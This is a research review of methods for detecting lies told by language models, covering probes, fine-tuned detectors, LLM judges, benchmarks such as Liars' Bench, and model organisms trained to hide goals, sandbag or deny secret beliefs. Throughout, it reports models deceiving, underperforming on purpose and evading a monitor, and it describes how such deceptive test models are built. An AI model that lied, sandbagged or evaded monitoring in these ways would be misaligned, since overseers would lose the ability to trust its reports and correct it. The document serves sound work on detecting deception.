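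AUROC can also understate a probe's advantage over another detector. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares newer probes, trained to detect falsehoods, with a language model, Kimi K3, that monitors agents for sabotage. The two approaches had fairly similar AUROCs. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did. This was true for every agent, and for one large Qwen model the difference was 25 to 28 percentage points.

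An auditor with time to read 50 transcripts can sort all the transcripts by score and read the top 50. The useful measure is then how many of those 50 contain a lie, and the auditor doesn't need a fixed threshold or a high AUROC across the whole range. With 100 lies among 100,000 answers, the number of harmless answers that score as high as the lies matters far more than how well the probe ranks the rest.

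## Liars' Bench and its successors: transfer from one kind of lie to another

Apollo trained its probe on short factual statements and tested it in a few other settings. Researchers need a wider collection of lies to test more generally whether a detector built on one kind of lie works on another. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published one, Liars' Bench, in 2025. Al Zami and colleagues describe it as containing 72,863 responses, some lies and some honest, in seven datasets. The responses were generated by four open-weight models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B.

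The datasets differ in why the model lies and in whether it lies about the world or about itself.

| Dataset | What the lying model does | Lies among Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Follows an instruction to deceive about facts | 3,045 of 5,432 |
| Convincing game | Tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 167 of 267 |
| Insider trading | Hides its use of a forbidden tip | 423 of 1,080 |
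| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous topic | 134 of 2,134 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 139 of 2,139 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | Separate fine-tuned models |
| Soft trigger | Answers falsely when a cue appears | Separate fine-tuned models |

An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts what the model asserts when not under pressure. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) explains that, for the gender secret, the model has lied if it denies knowing the user's gender but parallel tests show that it knows. Such checks can go wrong, and Cooney and colleagues found noisy labels in the harm-pressure data.

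### How the detectors did

Kretschmar and colleagues tested black-box and white-box detectors. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect the lies in the knowledge report, because nothing in the transcript shows whether the model being judged knew the answer. Their main probe used pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, much like Apollo's. Its balanced accuracy was near chance on most datasets at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

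The probe used activations from layer 20 of Llama's 80 layers. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at layer 40.

| AUROC on Llama | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.78 |

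The layer-20 probe appeared to separate lies from honest answers perfectly on the convincing game, but on the knowledge report it nearly always gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Moving to layer 40 corrected the ranking on the knowledge report but reversed it on insider trading. At the benchmark's threshold, the layer-40 probe still flagged none of the knowledge report's lies.

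In these results, the choice of layer makes little difference on the convincing game and instructed deception. Those were two of the three datasets that Natarajan and colleagues sampled when they found that the choice of layer hardly matters, which may explain why their finding seems to conflict with the results here.

Probing a deeper layer doesn't always improve transfer either. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes for Mistral on a different collection of lies, consisting of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. On the knowledge report, a logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Probes that could represent more complicated patterns did no better.

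### The same words, true and false

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the detector consistently ranks lies below honest answers because the model represents a false denial of knowledge as the reverse of a direct fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the layer-20 probe's AUROC of 0.12 comes largely from the wording of the answers. Of Llama's 139 lies in the knowledge report, 125 are denials such as "I do not know the answer." Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are denials, since most truthfully say that the model does know. A rule that flags every denial therefore catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 7% of the honest answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the activations. A detector that happened to give denials low scores would have an AUROC of about 0.08.

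High scores on this dataset need the same caution. Kretschmar and colleagues also trained a probe on examples from the knowledge report itself, to see how well a probe could do. It reached an AUROC of 0.97, not far above the denial rule's.

Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by using only the 190 replies that were word for word the same denial, 78 of them lies. They compared each detector with 1,000 random directions in activation space. The middle 95% of the random directions had scores as high as 0.733, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so their activations differ in many ways that have nothing to do with lying.

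One of their detectors, the deceptive-role direction, separates deceptive roles from honest ones, including new roles that deny knowledge they have. Its AUROC was 0.912 on the whole knowledge report but only 0.721 on the identical replies, no better than the best random directions. A related direction, built only from the new roles, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, because it had learned to recognise denials.

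They then built a direction meant to detect knowledge. They wrote 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denial after every question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. Since the reply never varies, its wording can't produce the difference. (An AI assistant, Claude Opus, wrote the questions.)

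| Identical or nearly identical replies | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Upper end of the range for random directions | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |

The direction clearly beats chance on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. The Gemma test had only 34 lies. These results are some evidence that activations can separate a lie from an honest answer with the same words. But the layer-40 probe trained on instructed lies did about as well on Llama (0.779), and the questions still differ between the lies and the honest answers. A stricter test would put the same question to two copies of a model, only one of which has learned the answer.

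Strict cutoffs lower the results further. The table shows the largest share of lies that any of Al Zami and colleagues' six detectors caught when the cutoffs were set using each dataset's own honest answers.

| Honest answers flagged | Llama | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% of lies caught | 43% | 23% | 3% |
| 10% | 77% | 78% | 59% | 17% |

These figures are somewhat generous, because to match them a user would need labelled honest answers from each new setting to place the cutoff. With a single cutoff set on ordinary instructions, the knowledge direction flagged 23% of Llama's honest answers instead of the intended 1%.

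### Training a model to report its own lies

Probes may transfer badly because a linear classifier is too simple, or because the lies they are trained on are artificial. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, an Anthropic Fellows programme project. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, then fine-tuned whole language models to detect the lies.

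The settings put models under different kinds of pressure. In one, the model must find a winning chess move after a warning that playing too well will lead to its permanent shutdown. In another, earlier examples teach it that the answer marked with a star is correct. It then picks a starred answer that is wrong and gives a plausible explanation that never mentions the star. In other settings, the model flatters a user's mistaken opinion or speaks for a company with something to hide.

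To label an answer, the researchers asked the question neutrally and then again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with access to the correct answer and other background information. This review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the changes concerned flattery, where a model may have given a different second answer by chance. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples (82%).

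In the main experiment, Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned on half the kinds of lie to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter, then tested on the other half.

| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Kinds of lie seen in training, before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| Kinds of lie seen in training, after fine-tuning | 0.95 |
| Kinds of lie not seen in training, after fine-tuning | 0.70 to 0.75 |

On kinds of lie absent from its training data, the fine-tuned detector barely beat the same model with a good prompt and no fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 training examples, and neither more training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap.

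The detectors did transfer between settings that looked alike. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw ASCII art helped detect the chess lies, since both involve pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned what each setting looks like rather than what the lies have in common.

Poor labels could also be part of the explanation. Random errors can't have been very common in the final labels, or the AUROC on familiar lies would have been well below 0.95. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. If the labels for role-play mostly record that the model adopted a character, a detector can learn to recognise the character, score well, and then fail on a setting whose labels contain a different kind of mistake. The researchers say they find even their best labels difficult to trust.

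They also doubt that a model can always report why it gave an answer. In the star example, the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no information about what determined the choice. Fine-tuning the model to answer "Did you lie?" would then train it to report something it can't know.

Larger models often did better with no training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Models were better at judging a transcript as if another AI had written it than at reporting on themselves. These AUROCs look far better than the judge's results on the Liars' Bench knowledge report, where it failed, but the tasks differ. A large model can spot many of the lies in this study because it can produce the correct answer itself or detect the pressure in the conversation. Neither helps when the only question is whether another model had certain knowledge. Some prompts also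 included the definitions of lying that GPT-5 had used to assign the labels, which may have raised the models' agreement with the labels.

### One general detector or several narrow ones

Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should stop looking for a universal detector and instead decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion, forgery and white lies. They then trained a probe on each pair for Gemma 2 9B and tested all the probes on ten datasets.

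| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| The best single probe, chosen on separate samples | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast, because the researchers chose each probe by its results on the test data. Picking the highest of 16 scores raises the average even if the probes differ only by luck. The researchers checked for this by choosing a probe on one half of a dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage is real. But this check requires labelled lies from the new setting.

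The evidence is weaker for a company that knows only which kind of lie it fears. In artificial datasets built around each of 16 kinds, the matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 cases, compared with three expected by chance. It beat the probe based on Apollo's instructions in 12. The 16 kinds also overlap a great deal. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies scored so similarly that they may be detecting much the same thing.

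Running many narrow detectors together can also raise the false alarm rate. If a company runs all 16 probes and each flags 1% of honest answers, together they could flag up to 16%. Keeping the total at 1% would require a much stricter threshold for each probe, so each would catch fewer lies. A narrow detector therefore makes most sense for a company with one specific worry, such as a model that hides its abilities during a safety test. An auditor who doesn't know what a model might lie about needs a more general detector.

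*Telling FIBS* makes the best case for a general detector, using probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. In nearly all the training examples, either the conversation or common knowledge shows that the statement is false. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the text. In one test, eight fine-tuned models denied having a hidden goal, and the probes had to tell false denials from true ones. The AUROC was 0.90 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers suspect that the last model didn't believe it had the goal.

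This is much better transfer than the earlier studies found, though the probes may not account for all of it. The researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after each denial. A simple baseline that used only the model's own probabilities for admitting or denying a lie had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

It is also unclear whether the variety of the training data made the difference. Performance at monitoring agents kept rising up to about 153,000 examples, but every smaller training set contained all 28 families, so the experiment did not test whether more kinds of lie help. Results from other studies are mixed. Hopkins and colleagues saw no benefit from variety, and Moustafa and colleagues found that a mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set. Variety did seem to help in the tests by Al Zami and colleagues.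 Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while those trained on all the other datasets together averaged 0.850.

A large training set does not guarantee that a probe will pass tests for false cues. Von Klinski and colleagues examined eight earlier probes, and all eight failed at least one of these tests, including one trained on 129,776 responses.

A detector can also transfer well for reasons unconnected with deception. When Al Zami and colleagues excluded the knowledge report, their best direction on Llama separated flattering roles from blunt ones. It involved no deceptive role, yet its average AUROC on the remaining datasets was 0.936. A detector that works on many kinds of lie may also work on only some models. Their deceptive-role direction did well on Llama, Mistral and Gemma but had an average AUROC of 0.453 on Qwen.

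### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Medical researchers with data from several hospitals have a standard way to test for this kind of failure, called internal-external cross-validation. Collins and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Build the final model on the data from all the hospitals.
2. Set one hospital aside and repeat the whole process of building the model on the others.
3. Test the resulting model on the hospital left out, measuring both ranking and calibration.
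4. Repeat until every hospital has been left out once, then examine how much the results vary.

Ordinary cross-validation mixes patients from every hospital into each part of the data, so the model is never tested on an unfamiliar hospital. This procedure instead tests the model on a hospital left out of its training data, and the final model still uses data from every patient. Like refitting a probe, the procedure tests the method of building the model rather than one fixed set of weights.

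Researchers got reassuring results when they tested a model of deterioration in covid-19 patients in this way on nine regions of the UK. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) tested a model of recovery after a brain haemorrhage by leaving out each of 14 studies in turn. The average AUROC was 0.74, close to the 0.77 from internal validation, but the individual results ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. A team that externally validated the model on only one of those studies could have judged it useless or excellent, depending on the study.

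Internal validation can miss a model's failure to transfer to new settings. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* covers 328 dialysis patients at four centres. The model's AUROC was 0.723 on its own data and 0.701 after a bootstrap correction for overfitting. It fell to 0.601 when each centre was held out in turn, and was 0.462 at one centre. The calibration slope was 0.867 after the bootstrap correction but 0.362 in the held-out test.

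The natural way to test whether a lie detector transfers is to leave a kind of lie out of its training data. Al Zami and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.850 comes from such a test, in which they trained a probe on five datasets and tested it on the sixth. Without the knowledge-report dataset, the average was 0.915. If both averages come from the same probes, the AUROC on the knowledge report was only about 0.52. The average alone would hide a failure on the one dataset where the transcript doesn't help to detect the lie. Hopkins and colleagues' design is harsher because it leaves out half the kinds of lie at once.

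A full version would need to define carefully what counts as a separate kind of lie. Both harm-pressure datasets use questions from the same collection on hazardous topics, so training a probe on one exposes it to much of the other's subject matter. Researchers should leave them out together. The same applies to the chess lies and the denials of drawing ability.

Researchers must also make every choice again without the omitted lies, including the layer, the training prompts and the threshold. Al Zami and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they designed their new roles after seeing earlier detectors fail on the knowledge report, so this dataset was no longer a blind test. The dataset behind *Telling FIBS* would suit this design well, because each of its 28 families could be left out in turn. Researchers could leave out monitored models in the same way, at least for black-box detectors,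 which don't need refitting.

Results should include the range as well as the average. *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism* does this for a clinical model by pooling the results from each omitted study and giving a 95% prediction interval for a new one. The interval would be wide for detectors. The deceptive-role direction of Al Zami and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.91, 0.91, 0.98 and 0.98 on Llama's five datasets. Their standard deviation is 0.11, twice the 0.055 that van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated for cardiovascular models. The standard deviation for the benchmark's layer-20 probe is 0.40. With only five results, a rough 95% prediction interval for the deceptive-role direction on a sixth kind of lie runs from about 0.57 to 1.

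Testing more kinds of lie would narrow that interval, though not below the real variation between them. Clinical researchers often have far more groups. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the example of a heart failure study that covered 225 general practices.

*Untapped potential of multicenter studies* warns that good results across the available hospitals do not guarantee that a model will work in a type of care that none of them provides. The lies in Liars' Bench came from instructions, staged pressure or deliberate fine-tuning, so holding out each kind in turn can't show how a detector would do on lies that a model tells for some other reason.

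## The UK AI Security Institute's test models: establishing that a model lied

To test a lie detector, researchers first have to determine correctly which answers are lies. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that nobody could yet do this for strategic deception, the kind of lying that matters most to safety, and that the necessary labelled examples did not yet exist. In strategic deception, a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, such as passing a safety test. To label an answer as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

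### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Some false statements are closer to reflexes than to strategic deception, in which a speaker says something false because of what the listener will conclude. If researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, those answers are probably closer to reflexes. A detector that responds only to strategic deception might not flag them, and the test would wrongly count this as a failure.

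Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a model lied. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation to find out which. One could do the same with a dog that whines to go out and then only plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining gets it let out.

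Role-play causes a different problem. In a prompt from MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" before assuring the President that all the documents were safe. MASK counts this as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote such a prompt, it often answered AI safety researcher, but it seldom gave that answer for prompts from real users. The question itself may have drawn Gemini's attention to how artificial the prompts were.

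A model may also say something false because it is trying to follow instructions. In an early, since-revised version of a Liars' Bench dataset, a user said that the correct answer would help them build a weapon and asked for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Because it disclosed this, it was probably not trying to deceive the user.

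Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. But after a MASK scenario, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere.

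They considered whether Gemini was only obeying its system prompt, but rejected that explanation because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect. That evidence isn't decisive, because a model that follows instructions literally would also stop pretending when told to, but would have no pretence to stop if the prompt had never mentioned one. Still, the example is a problem for any study that establishes what a model believes in one conversation and assumes it believes the same in another. Pacchiardi and colleagues, Hopkins and colleagues and the developers of Liars' Bench all labelled lies this way.

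People's beliefs are easier to infer than a chatbot's, because people act on them. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2023) give the example of someone who keeps investing in the stock market and presumably believes it will rise, even if they never say so. A chatbot only produces text, so researchers have little besides its other statements to compare a statement with.

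Smith and colleagues examined five ways around these problems. They consider all five worth pursuing but none sufficient.

| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect any statement the model knows to be false, whatever its motive | Researchers still have to establish what the model knows, and decide whether fiction counts |
| Label answers using the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
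| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Researchers still have to check that the model adopted it, especially if it is implausible |
| Study models in realistic tasks, for example as coding agents | Their behaviour has more possible explanations, and the models of 2025 may not have deceived strategically at all |
| Train detectors on simple lies and hope they work on complex ones | Without examples of complex lies, nobody can check whether they do |

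Cooney and colleagues combined the first three in 2026.

### Seven earlier families of test models

Safety researchers often test detectors on model organisms, which are models they have trained to show a known bad behaviour. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words with no sense that they are false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models, all with public weights, to see what evidence of belief their developers had offered.

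| Family | What the models do | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Perform badly unless the prompt contains a password | None sought |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Do the same, with other odd behaviours as distractions | None sought |
| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and avoid confessing it | None sought |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word without saying it | The word is absent from the training data, but the model may only have learned which hints to give |
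| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction while denying they can decode it | The decoded instruction is absent from the training data, which leaves the same doubt |
| Soft Trigger | Answer falsely when a cue appears | The test cues are new, but related in meaning to the training cues |
| Gender Secret | Act on a belief about the user's gender and deny having it | The belief affects answers to new questions |

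Only the last family offers fairly strong evidence that a model lied. The developers of the Sandbagging Auditing Games wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", so a detector that finds no lie in such a model may be right. The models are still useful for auditing exercises, in which a team tries to discover a hidden behaviour, and most of their developers built them for that purpose.

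Many of these models are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Without special training, it falsely confessed to hidden goals on four of 22 questions and to deliberate underperformance on three of 11. When Cooney and colleagues asked about four of the AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed to each on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. If an ordinary Llama says it has a hidden goal when it doesn't, a fine-tuned Llama's denial of one may also be an error rather than a lie. This matters less for lies about ordinary facts, which don't require self-knowledge.

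Some labels in the Liars' Bench data on hazardous questions also look wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answer key for Llama's responses. It disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, though the checking model makes mistakes too. If the key is wrong, a response labelled as a lie may be a correct answer.

### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

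Cooney and colleagues then made their own test models by training seven hidden behaviours into two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They dropped one of the 14 resulting models because it didn't lie consistently. Four of the behaviours came from AuditBench: steering users away from anything that harms animals, giving only praise to Anthropic researchers, inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and promoting itself over other models. Two were beliefs, one that the user is female and one that the user is male. The seventh was deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English.

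The training had four main steps:

1. The researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly before answering, but to deny it in the answer itself.
2. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote about 2,000 questions for each behaviour, some that called for it and others that marked its limits. The researchers added ordinary trivia questions.
3. The Qwen model answered the questions with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections.
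4. The researchers removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses, including the reasoning.

To test the detectors, they asked each model directly about its hidden behaviour and about similar topics on which it had nothing to hide. The gender models, for example, were asked 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 control questions on topics such as age or hair colour. A denial is a lie in the first group and honest in the second, so its wording reveals little about whether it is a lie, though the two groups still differ in topic.

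The researchers checked for belief in two ways. First, they discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on written reasoning, so a model could have learned to write "the user is female" without believing it. They therefore also gave the gender and maths models new tasks in which the belief mattered but was not mentioned. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. A model that believed the user was female wrote the feminine *allée*.

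The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. A rate of 100% would not be expected, because a model can often answer well without using the belief. By comparison, the Liars' Bench model that was supposed to believe its user was male assumed the user was male 49% of the time, and an earlier model with the female belief did so 23% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, including word puzzles that disguised the maths.

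This evidence is better than the evidence for the earlier families, but its quality varies. The maths result still relies on written reasoning, as does part of the gender result, which counts cases where the assumption appeared only in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues report no tests of this kind for the seven models with AuditBench behaviours, so the evidence of what those models believed is what they wrote before answering.

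### Prompted lies in 31 models

The study compared four detectors. One was GPT-5.5 Pro, acting as a judge that could see the model's reasoning. Another was a probe that followed Apollo Research's method, with the corrected threshold. A third followed the method of Pacchiardi and colleagues, which uses the model's probabilities of answering yes and no to 50 unrelated questions.

The fourth detector, Did-You-Lie, was new and was named after the question put to the model. To train it, Cooney and colleagues had models say which country a city is in, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then admit it, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked each model whether it had lied and trained a probe on the activations at its yes-or-no answer. Because some models that had lied denied it, the probe could not just learn to repeat the model's answer.

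The researchers first tested the detectors on lies about trivia, using 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. The reasons for lying ranged from direct orders to pressure and role-play, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Across 31 models, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a standard index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with capability. The results for individual models were much less regular.

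| Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Capability index | Apollo-style probe | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Much of the judge's improvement may come from whether it had any reasoning to read. Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models don't write out their reasoning before they answer, and the judge's balanced accuracy on those four was between 0.52 and 0.60. On every other model it was at least 0.74, and usually above 0.9.

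For the other detectors, the trend is some evidence against the worry that smarter models' lies will be harder to detect, but it applies only to lies that a prompt asked for or encouraged. The researchers also chose the detectors' settings using other trivia lies of the same general kind, so this was a fairly easy test.

### Trained lies

The detectors other than the judge did much worse on the 13 test models.

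| Median | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy on trained lies was 0.82. Cooney and colleagues say the prompted results come from the same base models, but the medians don't match their separate results for those two models, which were 0.93 and 0.88 for Did-You-Lie and 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated questions. By those figures, Did-You-Lie lost more accuracy than the table suggests, and the unrelated questions lost less.

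The two probes had the same AUROC on trained lies, so Did-You-Lie's higher balanced accuracy came from a threshold that worked better in the new setting. The researchers had set both thresholds on ordinary instructions, as Apollo's paper describes.

The damage that Duan found in frozen probes can't explain these results, because Cooney and colleagues refitted all three detectors for each test model. But they changed the source of the lies from a prompt to training and, at the same time, the subject from trivia to hidden behaviour.

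To separate the two, they gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender models and tested the detectors on it. The Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions still performed at about chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they evidently do poorly on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. Did-You-Lie, however, reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained gender models seems to come from the fine-tuning. This comparison covers only one behaviour and one base model.

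The test models may also be easier to catch lying than a model that learned to lie in some other way. Their training data came from a model following a system prompt, so their lies probably still resemble prompted ones. Nobody had trained them to evade the detectors, either.

### Why the judge had an advantage

The judge scored 0.82 partly because of how Cooney and colleagues chose the cases, as they acknowledge. They discarded every response whose reasoning didn't show the hidden belief, and the judge read that same reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A judge that catches 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40 has caught 54% of the lies. If researchers discard those 40 before the test, the same judge appears to catch 90%.

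Medical researchers call a similar problem incorporation bias. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) say it occurs when the decision about who has the disease depends partly on the test under study. It makes the test's sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. In one of their examples, two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure without seeing the result of the blood test under study, but they did see the chest X-rays. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was then the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which shows only that the cardiologists had relied on it.

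The judge's own verdicts played no part in the labels, so its case differs slightly. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, distinguish strict incorporation bias from errors that arise when a test and its reference standard use the same source. They reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the labels came from experts who had read the same images as the AI, so both could miss a lesion that didn't show up in the image. One company's software had a sensitivity of 92.3% in one study, measured against people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% in another, measured against specialists reading separate three-dimensional scans. The two studies also differed in their patients and size, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

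To solve this problem, the labels have to come from information that the test doesn't use. Hiding the AI's verdict from the experts would not be enough, because they would still be looking at the same image as the AI. For the judge, using separate information could mean labelling lies by how a model behaves on other tasks, such as the French translations, and keeping the lies that don't show in its reasoning.

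Discarding cases can itself mislead. Kohn and colleagues describe a study in which 96% of children with appendicitis had pain in the lower right abdomen, but so did 95% of children without appendicitis. The pain seemed useless as a sign because the study included only children who had surgery for suspected appendicitis, and surgeons rarely operated on a child without that pain.

Incorporation bias matters most when a test looks excellent, and a biased study can still be informative if the test performs poorly. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) discusses a study of scans for blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as blocked if a neurosurgeon decided to operate, and the neurosurgeons had seen the scans. The scans still performed poorly, so their real accuracy was probably even worse.

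By that reasoning, the probes' poor results deserve more trust than the judge's good one. But if some test models didn't hold their hidden beliefs, some of the statements counted as lies were not lies, and a good probe would have seemed to fail on them. The judge's success can't rule this out, because it also depends on the written reasoning.

### The circularity of proving a lie

Researchers could avoid the judge's advantage by using a different kind of evidence for belief, but to show that a model lied, they would still have to show that it believed the opposite of what it said. A method that shows this is already a kind of lie detector, a problem Cooney and colleagues call a circularity. Anyone who builds test models therefore has to leave out lies that no method can expose in any setting. It is also unclear whether making a belief visible to one method makes it easier to detect with other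 methods.

Doctors have partial remedies for an imperfect reference standard. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, mention combining several tests into one standard, or checking whether a test's results relate to what later happens to patients. Researchers could similarly combine evidence about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish evidence from a model's behaviour, from its internal activations and from how it acquired the belief. If all three agree, an error is less likely, though the combined standard would still miss lies that none of them can reveal.

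The second remedy also has a counterpart in the games that Smith and colleagues propose, in which players sometimes gain by lying. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them receives a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is useful, and nobody has had to label any lies. The game needs careful design, though. In Werewolf, for example, some players have a secret role and usually need to lie about it, so a detector could succeed by recognising the role rather than the lies. Researchers would have to test the detector on other games as well.

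### A weak hope and a strong one

How much the circularity matters depends on what a detector is for. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several for auditors. A detector might still help if it responded to something that often accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. To test this hope, researchers only need models that secretly do something harmful, and don't have to prove what those models believe. Auditors can't rely on a lie detector alone, because a model might be unaware that it has a harmful goal and could honestly deny it.

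Ideally, detectors would support confident claims about what a model believes, even if the model is trying to hide it. A company might want to claim, for example, that there is less than a 5% chance that its model believes it has a goal of escaping the company's control. Evidence about a model's beliefs would be valuable because a single harmful act could be a mistake, whereas a model that knows it has a harmful goal is more likely to try again.

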